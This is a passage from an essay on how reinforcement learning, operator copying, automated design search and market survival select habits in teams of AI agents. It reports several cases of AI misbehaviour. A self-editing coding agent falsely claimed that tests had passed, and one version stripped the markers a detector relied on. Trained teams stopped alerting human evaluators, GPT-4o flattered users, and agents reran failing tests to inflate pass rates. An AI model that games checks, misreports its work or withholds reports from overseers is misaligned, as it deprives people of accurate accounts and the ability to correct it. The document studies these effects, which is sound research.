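- $a$ is what the agent did, and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that a model with weight $\theta$ does it.
- $r$ is the reward.
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The derivative gives the direction in which the weight must move to make the action more likely. The reward determines how far it moves.

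Suppose an agent double-checks a repair with probability 0.2, and that checking earns 1 while skipping earns 0.5. Let the weight be the log-odds of checking, log(0.2/0.8), or −1.386. The derivative is then 0.8 (the probability of skipping) after a check and −0.2 after a skip. At a learning rate of 1, the weight changes by the derivative times the reward, so a check raises it by 0.8 and a skip lowers it by 0.1. The agent checks one time in five, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. This raises the weight to −1.306, a probability of about 0.213. About 40 average steps would bring the probability to 0.9, and about 230 would bring it to 0.99.

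If checking and skipping both earned 1, the average change would be 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. But a single check would still raise the probability of checking to 0.36, and a single skip would lower it to 0.17, so a chance run of checks or skips could entrench either habit. Developers reduce this problem by subtracting the average reward from each reward before applying the rule. Then nothing changes when both actions earn the same. With the original rewards, the average reward is 0.6. A skip earns less than that, so even a skip makes checking slightly more likely, and the average change is still 0.08.

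### Competition between behaviors

There is one model before the training step and one after it, and no agent is eliminated, so "reinforcement" seems a better name for the process than "selection". But the probabilities of checking and skipping must add up to 1, so skipping loses exactly what checking gains. Checking would also stop becoming more likely if skipping began to earn 1, even if checking still earned as much as before. Connections do not compete in this way under Hebb's rule.

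The arithmetic also resembles the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its share times its advantage over the average. Here that rate is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08, the same number as before. The replicator equation applies this number to the share itself, while the policy gradient applies it to the log-odds, which moves the share much less. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes this difference and adds that a variant of the policy gradient, called the natural gradient, recovers the replicator equation. In our example, the natural gradient would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.292 in one step, as would the discrete-time version of the equation in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019).

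The shared equation doesn't prove that training is selection. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, the match appears as the learning steps become very small and doesn't depend on the size of any population. The way developers run the training is better evidence. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents attempt the same task 16 times, and for most tasks they scored each attempt against the average of the 16. They discarded any set in which all 16 earned the same reward. So the attempts competed with one another, and each one's influence on the model depended on how well the others did.

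Training therefore seems to select among behaviors, provided that the rival ones occurred. If the model double-checked in every training attempt, the reward for checking can't explain why it checks instead of skipping. The losing behavior never disappears completely, because the model always gives it some small probability. That makes it easier for skipping to return if circumstances change, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why the model now usually checks.

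### One score for the team or one for each agent

When several agents work together, developers must decide what to count in each agent's reward. In the last section's example, each checker added 0.17 to the score of each member of a team of ten, and lost 0.3 for the time it spent checking. Suppose ten agents with separate weights learn from those scores.

If each agent's reward is its own score, a check changes that reward by 0.17 − 0.3 = −0.13, and training makes checking rarer. If every agent's reward is the team's average score, a check changes it by 0.17 − 0.03 = 0.14, because the checker's loss of 0.3 is averaged over all ten members. Training then makes checking more common. The work and its results are the same in both cases, but checking spreads only when the reward includes its effect on the other agents.

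A shared reward is hard to learn from. If each of the other nine agents checks a fifth of the time, their choices alone give the team's average a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is more than the 0.14 that the tenth agent's check contributes. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed. *LangMARL* (2026) describes it as deriving a separate learning signal for each agent from a shared reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses free-riding, in which an agent that contributes little is rewarded for its teammates' work.

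One remedy is to go back to the point where an agent acted, substitute another action, and let the rest of the team finish again. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) develops this method for language-model teams. It can require many extra runs, so other methods estimate the difference the action made. *COSAC* (2026) tested one such estimate on four very small models that answered science questions in turn, with rewards ranging from individual correctness to agreement within the team. Crediting each agent separately gave the best learning curve at every mixture, although at one mixture a rival method finished slightly ahead, within the error bars. These methods still credit an agent with its effect on the *team's* reward, so they help it learn faster without changing which effect determines what it learns.

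The ten agents might also all run on one model. Whether that model learns what is good for all its copies depends on the reward. If each copy's reward is its own score, checking still lowers that score by 0.13, and the copy gets no credit for helping the other nine. Training then moves the shared weights toward skipping until hardly any copy checks, although every copy would score higher if all ten checked.

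Shared weights do remove competition for places within the team. After each step every copy has the same new habit, so a copy that skips checks can't replace one that does them. To find out whether the loop acts on the group or on its members, we have to look at whose results count toward the reward, not just at who has the weights.

### Teams trained on a shared score

Moonshot AI avoided much of the credit problem by training only one agent. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel, up to 100 of them according to Kimi's announcement. The developers kept the sub-agents' weights fixed because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, about the next version, calls this "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". This training therefore couldn't have given a sub-agent the habit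 of double-checking its work, but the orchestrator could learn to assign a checker.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts: a bonus for creating sub-agents, a bonus for subtasks that the sub-agents finished, and a score for the final result. Without the first bonus, the orchestrator tended to do everything alone. With the first bonus but not the second, it could earn reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. The developers gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training. As with early wings, the cause that sustained the habit of dividing work changed over time. If the habit survives long after the bonuses have gone, the results probably sustain it.

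The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, while the same model working alone scored 60.6%. This gap overstates the benefit of teamwork, because the single agent scored 74.9% when it regularly discarded old material from its working memory.

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained the whole team. One model with 120 billion weights played a chief executive and up to eight specialists whom the executive could hire. The agents shared files and a message board, and had to finish before a deadline, which the developers extended from two hours to just over five during training. Every agent received the same credit for the team's result, with no attempt to measure individual contributions. Since no agent gains more credit than a teammate, the training has no counterpart to the within-team part of Price's equation. The developers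 compare the shared weights to a gene pool, in which successful specialist roles become more common.

After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests not used in training had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. The teams had also reorganized. In software-building tasks, "lead" roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Reviewing is close to our double-check, and nobody had told the agents to do more of it.

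Reviews may have spread because they catch mistakes, but Zarov and colleagues say they haven't established what each practice contributes to performance. Their training also penalized teams that hired fewer specialists than allowed, so reviewing might have spread partly because it gave unneeded specialists something harmless to do. The longer deadlines don't seem to explain the spread, because the amount of review text per hour also tripled. The researchers could repeat the training while preventing reviews from reaching the agents whose work they discuss. If reviewing became just as common, catching mistakes would not be the reason it spread.

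The evidence is better for coordination in general. Among teams attempting the same task, those that spent very little or a great deal of their time coordinating scored below average. The best amount was 5% to 15% of working time for small teams and 15% to 20% for large ones. This shows which competing teams did worse, although a team might also coordinate heavily because its work was going badly.

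Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing a team's score by the best score of a single agent with the same resources, so a ratio above 1 indicates a gain from working together. The ratio for the trained teams with eight specialists, compared with one agent that had to write the same amount of text, was about 1.12 on a test of professional work, 1.01 on difficult mathematical proofs and 0.90 on health questions. But the teams finished in about a third of the time. Training counted only what a team achieved before the deadline, so speed is probably a large part of the reason the division of labor persists.

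Training on a shared reward did not make the model cooperative in general. In a game where a risky joint hunt gives the best result if enough players join, the share who joined fell from 98% to 56%. In a simulated cyberattack, agents still refused to take part, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to almost none. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for telling outsiders anything, though they didn't test this. If they are right, protecting the team is not the function of the silence, because training never put quiet teams in competition with teams that reported.

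### What an outer loop can expose

Developers often train several models at once and keep the best, which adds a second loop around the first. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this outer loop can favor behavior that the inner loop discourages.

In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, with its past choice acting as the other player. Defecting earned it an extra half point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Always cooperating would average 0 points a round, and always defecting would average −0.5. The inner loop used a policy-gradient rule that counted only the current round's reward, so the agent learned to defect, as the researchers intended. They called the long-term advantage of cooperating a *hidden incentive* because it was real but didn't influence what the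 agent learned.

They then trained a population of such agents. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward didn't change, but in large populations the agents often ended up cooperating. Cooperation loses in every round, but an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a higher score when the outer loop compares agents.

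The researchers could largely prevent this by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to whichever agent came next. Mixing people between groups weakens group selection for a similar reason. The remedy worked less well with ten agents and replacement after every step, when agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also failed in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests more. Even without an outer loop, a different learning rule led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs.

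### An update that flattered its users

Changing the reward can also have unintended effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

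If that is right, the case comes close to meeting Elster's definition of a functional explanation. Flattery pleased users, and their ratings encouraged more of it. The company didn't intend this, and the users presumably didn't realize they were doing it. It is less clear that they benefited, because people rate an answer by how they feel at that moment, and the harm from encouraging a rash decision comes later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

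The evidence that ratings decided the outcome is incomplete. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, thought several changes may have contributed, and did not compare the update with and without the new reward. Its pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy. Most of them looked good and the trial users liked the model, though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The ratings also applied to single responses in separate conversations. If thousands of agents running on this model had begun to flatter one another, this feedback loop would have produced the flattery without responding to its effect on the group.

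OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. This was a decision by the company, not the result of retraining. It had released five major updates to the model in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Between updates, user ratings may accumulate, but the weights don't change, so a loop that works through retraining can act only about that often.

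Retraining can change a habit quickly, but only while the training is running. If the software company retrains its model at the end of each quarter on that quarter's repairs, some of the repairs that shaped an agent's habits will be nearly six months old when the next version replaces it. If the engineers fix the erratic tests in the meantime, the agents may keep rerunning them until the next version arrives.

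## Selection by operators and automated search

Between retrainings, the software company can still change its teams without altering the model's weights. It can copy a good team, edit an agent's instructions, or delete a team that draws too many complaints. Two teams running on the same model can behave quite differently because their instructions, tools and division of labor differ. The operator decides which of these arrangements to keep.

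### What the operator knows

When a manager orders a double-check knowing that it catches faults, the explanation is intentional. Cohen calls this a purposive elaboration, and Elster's fourth condition excludes it from functional explanation.

When the managers instead look only at complaint figures and copy their best team without knowing what makes it good, the spread of double-checking has a functional explanation in Elster's strict sense. The managers want fewer complaints, so the purpose may be theirs and not the team's, but they have no intentions about double-checking.

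Elster also requires that whoever produces the pattern doesn't intend its effect, but the agents here may intend it. If the second agent reruns the tests to catch faults, its reasoning explains why it reran them today, while the company's copying explains why most of its teams now contain agents that reason this way.

Developers of multi-agent systems often seem to keep what works without knowing why. Fan and colleagues argue that development still proceeds largely by trial and error. Developers change how a team of agents is organized, see the score rise, and can't tell which change was responsible or whether the team simply used more computing.

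In a third case, the managers copy a well-known company's teams because everyone in the industry admires them. If those teams double-check, the habit spreads, but not because it reduces faults. (The teams might be admired for a low fault count that double-checking produced, in which case the habit does spread because it reduces faults, though indirectly.) Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who imitate one another's AI assistants, and they acknowledge leaving out brand loyalty and every other reason for copying besides earnings. Even so, earnings affect copying less in their model than one might expect. When two users earn the same, one copies the other half the time. When one earns as much as possible and the other as little as possible, the poorer user copies the richer one only 73% of the time. An arrangement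 could therefore spread quite far in this population by luck.

The company can find out which case it is in by offering its managers two teams to copy. One has an excellent record but doesn't double-check, and the other has a poor record but double-checks in the fashionable way. Managers who believe in double-checking would copy the first team and add double-checking. Managers who go by results would copy the first team as it is, and those who follow fashion would copy the second.

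In practice, the three will often occur together. An engineer might add a double-check after reading that a famous laboratory uses one, and the company might then keep it because complaints fell.

### The score decides

When an operator selects by results, selection can favor a habit only for its effect on what the operator measures. Suppose the company stops counting complaints and ranks its teams by the share of repairs that pass their tests. If a fault shows up in only half of test runs, a team that requires two successful runs cuts the share of faulty repairs that pass from a half to a quarter. A team that instead reruns the tests after a failure and reports the better result will pass three-quarters of them.

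By the company's measure, that team is the best and a team that requires two successful runs is the worst. Teams that copy the best one therefore adopt its habit of rerunning tests and release more faults. An engineer who only counted reruns might mistake the habit for double-checking, but its function is to raise the pass rate.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how far the measure controls what evolves. Each population had twenty agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. For 25 rounds the agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. In two conditions, each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, accuracy didn't matter, but each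 token (a short piece of text) that an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The third condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

The researchers ran each condition ten times. The average results were:

| What the rules rewarded | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
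|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Short answers | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Nothing | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" appeared where accuracy was rewarded, and "Silence is mandatory" appeared where brevity was. The agents and the model that rewrote the instructions had access to neither the rules nor the agents' results, so they could not have been planning for the reward. This makes the experiment an unusually clear case of keeping what works without knowing why.

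The collapse in accuracy illustrates Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. An agent writing 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one writing 160 lasted until the seventeenth. The rules selected for brevity, not for wrong answers, but agents that write less also calculate less, so wrong answers were selected too. A company that kept its cheapest teams would probably lose the double-check in the same way, without anyone wanting more faults.

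The condition without rewards is the most useful part of the design. Accuracy rose there too, by 29 points. With only ten runs the rise could be chance, but it could also mean that a model asked to rewrite instructions tends to make them more careful. Some of the improvement where accuracy was rewarded may therefore not be due to selection. That part is probably less than 29 points, because the unrewarded instructions were rewritten more often, with two agents replaced per round against fewer than one in the accuracy market. The final difference, 94% against 67%, is unlikely to be chance. The experiment doesn't show that the line about double-checking contributed to it. Deleting that line from the final instructions and measuring accuracy again would test this.

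### Searching for designs automatically

An operator can hand the whole process to a program. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had one language model write designs for systems in which several calls to a model work on a problem together. Their search has four steps:

1. An archive starts with known designs and their scores. In one of these designs, several copies of a model debate the answer.
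2. The designing model reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a program. It then reviews its own proposal twice to make sure it is new.
3. The design attempts a set of practice problems, and its success on them is its score. If the program fails to run, the designing model has up to five chances to repair it.
4. The design enters the archive with its score, and the designing model begins the next one.

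After 30 rounds on math problems in several languages, the best design solved 53.4% of separate test problems, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. On a set of visual puzzles, the figures were 13.7% and 8.0%. On graduate-level science questions the gain was within the margin of error, perhaps because the model lacked knowledge that better organization could not supply.

The winning design for the puzzles collected feedback from several simulated experts and combined ideas from the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds. Those ideas had not scored especially well when they first appeared. They lasted until the winning design used them because the archive keeps everything, not because of high scores. The winning design's high score can explain why people would choose to copy it once it was found.

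Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, made the choice of what to build on more systematic. Their search represents a team as a workflow, a program that fixes which model calls happen in what order. Each round picks an earlier workflow, has a language model change one thing about it, and runs the result five times on practice problems. The chance of picking workflow $i$ is:

$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

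- $n$ is the number of candidates, which are the best workflows so far and the blank one that began the search.
- $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$, and $s_{\max}$ is the best score.
- $\alpha$ is 0.4 and sets how much the scores matter.
- $\lambda$ is 0.2, the share of the choice that ignores scores.

Suppose three workflows score 90%, 88% and 80%, and their chances of being selected are 61%, 31% and 8%. If the weakest improves to 90%, the original leader's chance falls to 39%, although its own score hasn't changed. The workflows therefore compete in Garson's sense, unlike rocks lasting side by side on a beach.

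After 20 rounds of search, AFlow's workflows, run on a small model, averaged 80.3% over six tests of math, programming and reading. The best method designed by people averaged 76.0%, and workflows from the search by Hu and colleagues, which the AFlow researchers ran themselves, averaged 67.2%.

In the fifth round of a search for workflows to solve school math problems, the language model added a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning through them again. Accuracy fell, and the best workflow descended from a different branch. The surviving record of the search therefore includes rival workflows that were discarded.

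The records also complicate the explanation because they show the model that proposes changes which earlier changes raised the score. When it reuses a step, it may be acting like the manager who knows that double-checking works. Researchers could separate this influence from selection by hiding the scores from the proposing model while still using them to choose what to build on. If a step spread anyway, selection alone would be enough to explain it, as in the arithmetic experiment.

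### Agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the separate designer in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A coding agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own program. The edited copy attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it has. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

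These are single agents, though they can call on other models. One evolved change was to attempt a repair several times and have another model choose the best attempt. Along the winner's line of descent, an agent twice scored lower than its parent. A feature that arrived at one of those points can't have survived by raising the score at the time. Its line continued because even a weaker agent had some chance of becoming a parent.

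In a separate trial, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the agents that bears directly on double-checking. When its history was long enough, the model sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and that all had passed, when it had run nothing. The researchers scored each new version by how rarely this happened. The agent's program recorded markers whenever a tool really ran, and the detector looked for the same markers in text that the model had made up. One version reduced the false reports and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes because it no longer recorded the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Selection favored this change even though it did nothing to stop the false reports, which were the problem the researchers wanted to fix. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such tricks were more frequent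 when they didn't hide it.

Later systems change what the search selects for, or how much of itself an agent can modify. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is based on the observation that an agent with a good score doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure of a whole clade, which is an agent and its descendants. Under that measure, a habit could spread because it helps an agent's successors, even if it does nothing for the agent's own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the machine's score as 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. *Hyperagents* (2026) also makes the procedure for generating improvements editable, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed, and extends the search beyond programming. *FlowScout* (2026) searches for workflows, as AFlow does, guided by records of past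 tasks.

### How long a design stays good

Automated search is much faster than quarterly replacement. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and few companies' circumstances change enough in that time to alter what the search should look for. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about 44 dollars for a 20-round AFlow search.

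If a company installs the winning design and stops searching, no feedback loop maintains that design, and the next model may suit a different one. On a programming test run with GPT-4o mini, a workflow that AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%, while one found using GPT-4o mini scored 94.7%. Two of Hu and colleagues' designs for solving puzzles were nearly tied with GPT-3.5, at 13.7% and 12.7%, but scored 38.7% and 48.3% with the stronger Claude Sonnet, reversing their order. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weaker model needed an elaborate system of feedback that the stronger ones did better without.

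Some improvements carry over to a new model. The best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59.5% with a newer model, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. A change of model is a good time to check whether a habit still does what it was selected to do. If the company never searches again, the old selection explains how the design arose, but the design stays because nobody has replaced it.

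### Whose results count

AFlow scores and copies whole workflows, so its feedback acts on the group. In some other experiments where a group's behavior evolves, the feedback does not.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a giving game. Each agent began with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received double that amount. Givers could see how generous the recipient had recently been to someone else, but never met the same partner again. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving the survivors' strategies as advice. This process ran for ten generations.

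The results depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth grew over the generations in three of five runs. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, several promising runs collapsed. The Claude runs that succeeded began with average gifts of 50% or more, while the two that failed began with 44% and 47%.

A society in which everyone gives becomes far richer, but selection didn't favor richer societies, because none of them replaced a poorer one. The agents competed only with members of their own society, and a gift enriches a competitor. Generosity could spread by selection only if others rewarded it. In six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they displaced. Vallinder and Hughes also found that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who had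 advised them. Some of the growth may therefore have come from how the model rewrites advice, but the experiment had no condition without selection to measure this. The agents also knew that the richer half would survive, so they could plan for it.

Later work has extended this experiment but not repeated it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticizes the setup because the game has a fixed end, so purely self-interested players would have no reason to give. The agents didn't know when the end would come, which weakens the objection. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative, although OpenAI's earlier model had done worst in the giving game. Both the game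 and the models had changed, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

Willis and colleagues come closer to testing whether groups matter. Their simulated users choose a model and tell it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The users see roughly how well other users are doing, but not the other assistants' strategies. In one game, the assistants can pay into a common fund that doubles the money and shares it equally. When the assistants played in groups of 4, 40% of users ended up with public-spirited assistants, and users achieved 65% of the possible gains. In groups of 64, those figures fell to 11% and 4%.

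Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason that public spirit disappears in large groups but not in small ones. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited assistants by chance, and these groups do very well. But group size also changes how much a contributor loses. An assistant that contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Its net loss is nearly twice as large in the larger group, which alone would favor selfish assistants. To separate the two explanations, one could multiply the fund by 32 instead of 2 in the large groups, so that a contributor again gets back half a unit. If public spirit still disappeared, its decline would have more to do with how rarely large groups differ from one another.

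## Survival in markets

A software company whose teams release too many faults may lose its customers and go bankrupt. Its teams then disappear together, although nobody outside the company knows how they work and no operator has compared them. This kind of competition is the most commonly cited social counterpart of natural selection, and even Pettit made a possible exception for it. Jackson notes that economists seldom mention functions, yet some explain economic arrangements by their efficiency, which is a functional explanation.

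### Profit without foresight

The classic argument comes from Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assume that firms maximize profits, but Alchian objected that owners can't do this when they can't foresee the results of their plans. One plan might earn more on average than another but carry a bigger risk of loss, and either could turn out better. Economists can still predict that firms that make a profit will survive and those that make losses will disappear, whatever reasoning led to their plans.

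Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. If the gas supplies move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveler has changed course.

He applies the idea to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labor for each dollar of machinery now have lower costs than their competitors, so they are more likely to survive, and the industry ends up using less labor. Elster could find no way for employers' benefit from lower wages to cause labor-saving inventions. Here the benefit is each firm's own lower costs, which affect whether it survives.

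Luck can also keep a firm alive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. Alchian says that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, if the players' heirs took over. The chance that a pair is still playing after $2n$ tosses is about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, which for a million pairs gives 78 after ten years and 8 after a thousand, a little below his figures. So a firm's survival for a century is not evidence of good management until we know how many firms started at the same time.

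How common a practice becomes also depends on how many firms try it. Suppose 90 companies double-check their repairs and 10 release them to a few customers first. If 80% of the companies that double-check survive a recession, compared with 90% of the others, 72 of the 81 survivors (89%) still use the worse method. Curren points out that people can also reject an arrangement because they foresee that it won't work, so a practice may be missing because people rejected it before any firm tried it.

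In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup on costs, and sometimes they copy badly and find something better by accident. Alchian doubted that a single firm could find the best policy by trial and error, because when conditions keep changing it can't compare this year's result with what another policy would have earned.

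### What the loop needs

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists may treat firms *as if* they maximized their returns, because firms that come close to doing so will prosper and expand while the others lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal special issue, contrasts this with Alchian's milder view that selection favors firms that are better than their actual rivals. A function requires only the milder view, since only the rivals that actually existed count.

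Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral dissertation, using simple models of an industry. As Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls, the conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. Winter and Richard Nelson went on to write *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which the most profitable firms tend to drive others out of business. For that to happen, three conditions have to hold:

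1. *Firms' routines last.* If a company changed its methods every week, last year's profits would have nothing to do with the methods it uses now. Researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology had found that large firms set prices and output mostly by standard procedures, without working out the best choice each time.
2. *Profits feed growth.* A profitable company whose owners spend everything it earns will not displace anyone.
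3. *Failure removes firms, or at least shrinks them.* If a government or a rich parent company covers the losses, bad routines survive.

The second condition strongly affects speed. Suppose companies with a double-check earn 12% a year on their capital, the others earn 8%, and all of them reinvest all their profits. The companies with a double-check then need about 60 years to grow from a tenth of the industry to half of it. If all companies reinvest only half their profits, this takes about 115 years.

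### How strongly markets favor better firms

Economists have often had to measure a firm's efficiency by its sales because their data don't show prices and quantities separately. For example, two concrete plants might use the same labor and materials, but one makes 120 truckloads and sells them at $90 each, while the other makes 100 and sells them at $108 each. Both take in $10,800, so they look equally productive by sales, although the first makes 20% more concrete.

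Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), studied industries where they could see both prices and quantities. Producers that make more from the same inputs tend to charge less, while those with strong demand tend to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand each help a producer survive, but earlier studies based on sales mixed the two together and so understated both effects.

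This supports the view that markets favor efficient firms, since the effect is stronger than it had seemed. But markets select for profitability, and efficiency is only one contributor to it. A plant may also last because its customers will pay more, or because it and its rivals keep prices high together. So if most surviving software companies double-check their repairs, we can't infer that preventing faults kept them in business. We would need to compare them with companies that faced similar demand but didn't double-check.

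Some research is less encouraging about the speed and accuracy of selection. The introduction to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports that Carroll and Harrison (1994) built models of competition among organizations and set them to match many earlier findings. The models took a very long time to settle, and in many cases a weaker strategy that got an early foothold was never displaced. The introduction also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and luck. If luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, the firms with the best results got them mostly through luck, and selection can even work against the most skilled firms.

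Size can also protect a firm. Barnett (1997) argued that large organizations have institutional advantages that keep them alive even when they compete badly, while small ones must compete well to survive. He therefore predicted that large survivors would be weaker competitors, and found that they were.

All this mostly supports Elster's claim that social adaptation lags behind change, which makes it unsafe to infer, as Friedman did, that today's firms behave as if they maximized returns. But the lag is less of a problem for a modest functional explanation. In Alchian's example, the number of travelers on the roads without gas falls well before everyone still moving is on the right road. Likewise, preventing faults can help to explain why double-checking has become more common, even though many companies still don't do it. This explanation requires that companies continued to lose customers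 because of faults throughout the period. Imitation can also spread a practice faster than bankruptcies do.

### The firm and the people in it

If nine of a company's teams double-check their work but the tenth releases a fault that bankrupts the company, all ten disappear. The feedback loop therefore acts on the company, and it would favor a team's habit only for the habit's effect on the company's profits.

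Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), who develop Nelson and Winter's theory, use two terms from biology. Habits and routines are replicators, which get copied, and a firm is an interactor, which succeeds or fails as a unit. A habit can survive its firm's failure, because a bankrupt firm's employees take their habits to new jobs, much as the members of a defeated New Guinea clan scatter among their relatives' clans. The failure can even cause the habit to spread.

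Critics complained that firms' routines violate methodological individualism, since they belong to an organization and not to anyone in it. Winter replies that a theory of firms should start from people with habits and skills rather than the perfect calculators of economics textbooks. He cites an experiment by Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) indicating that a pair of people stores a joint routine in the same kind of memory as individual skills. So a group's routine is not mysterious, but it has to exist in somebody's memory or in a written record.

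AI agents could make this simpler. If an operator deletes a company's agents along with their instructions and notes, no employees are left to carry the routine elsewhere.

### Agents that pay their own running costs

In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, agents went bankrupt in an invented currency. A few projects have used real money. An early one was Terminal of Truths, a program by the researcher Andy Ayrey that posted absurd messages on the social network X. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a cryptocurrency token associated with it was briefly worth a total of $1 billion in December 2024.

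That month a company called Phala Network launched Spore.fun, which it designed as an evolutionary contest. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied it for four months and interviewed two of its developers. A Spore.fun agent runs in a sealed part of a computer's processor, so that even the machine's owner can't interfere with it. Its life has four stages:

1. The agent issues its own token and opens an account on X, where it posts jokes, price announcements and replies to attract buyers.
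2. It rents its computing with money from the token sale.
3. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. A program copies its settings, changes some of them at random, and starts one or more children.
4. If the token doesn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

The total value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it isn't money that the agent could spend. The settings include how often the agent posts and how it words its prompts. All the agents ran on the same language model.

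The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 18, 2025, all thirteen descendants were gone. The original agent was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million in total and about $114,000 in its wallet.

### What decided which agents lasted

Phala advertises that profitability determines survival and that the agents evolve without human intervention. The record doesn't fit either claim well.

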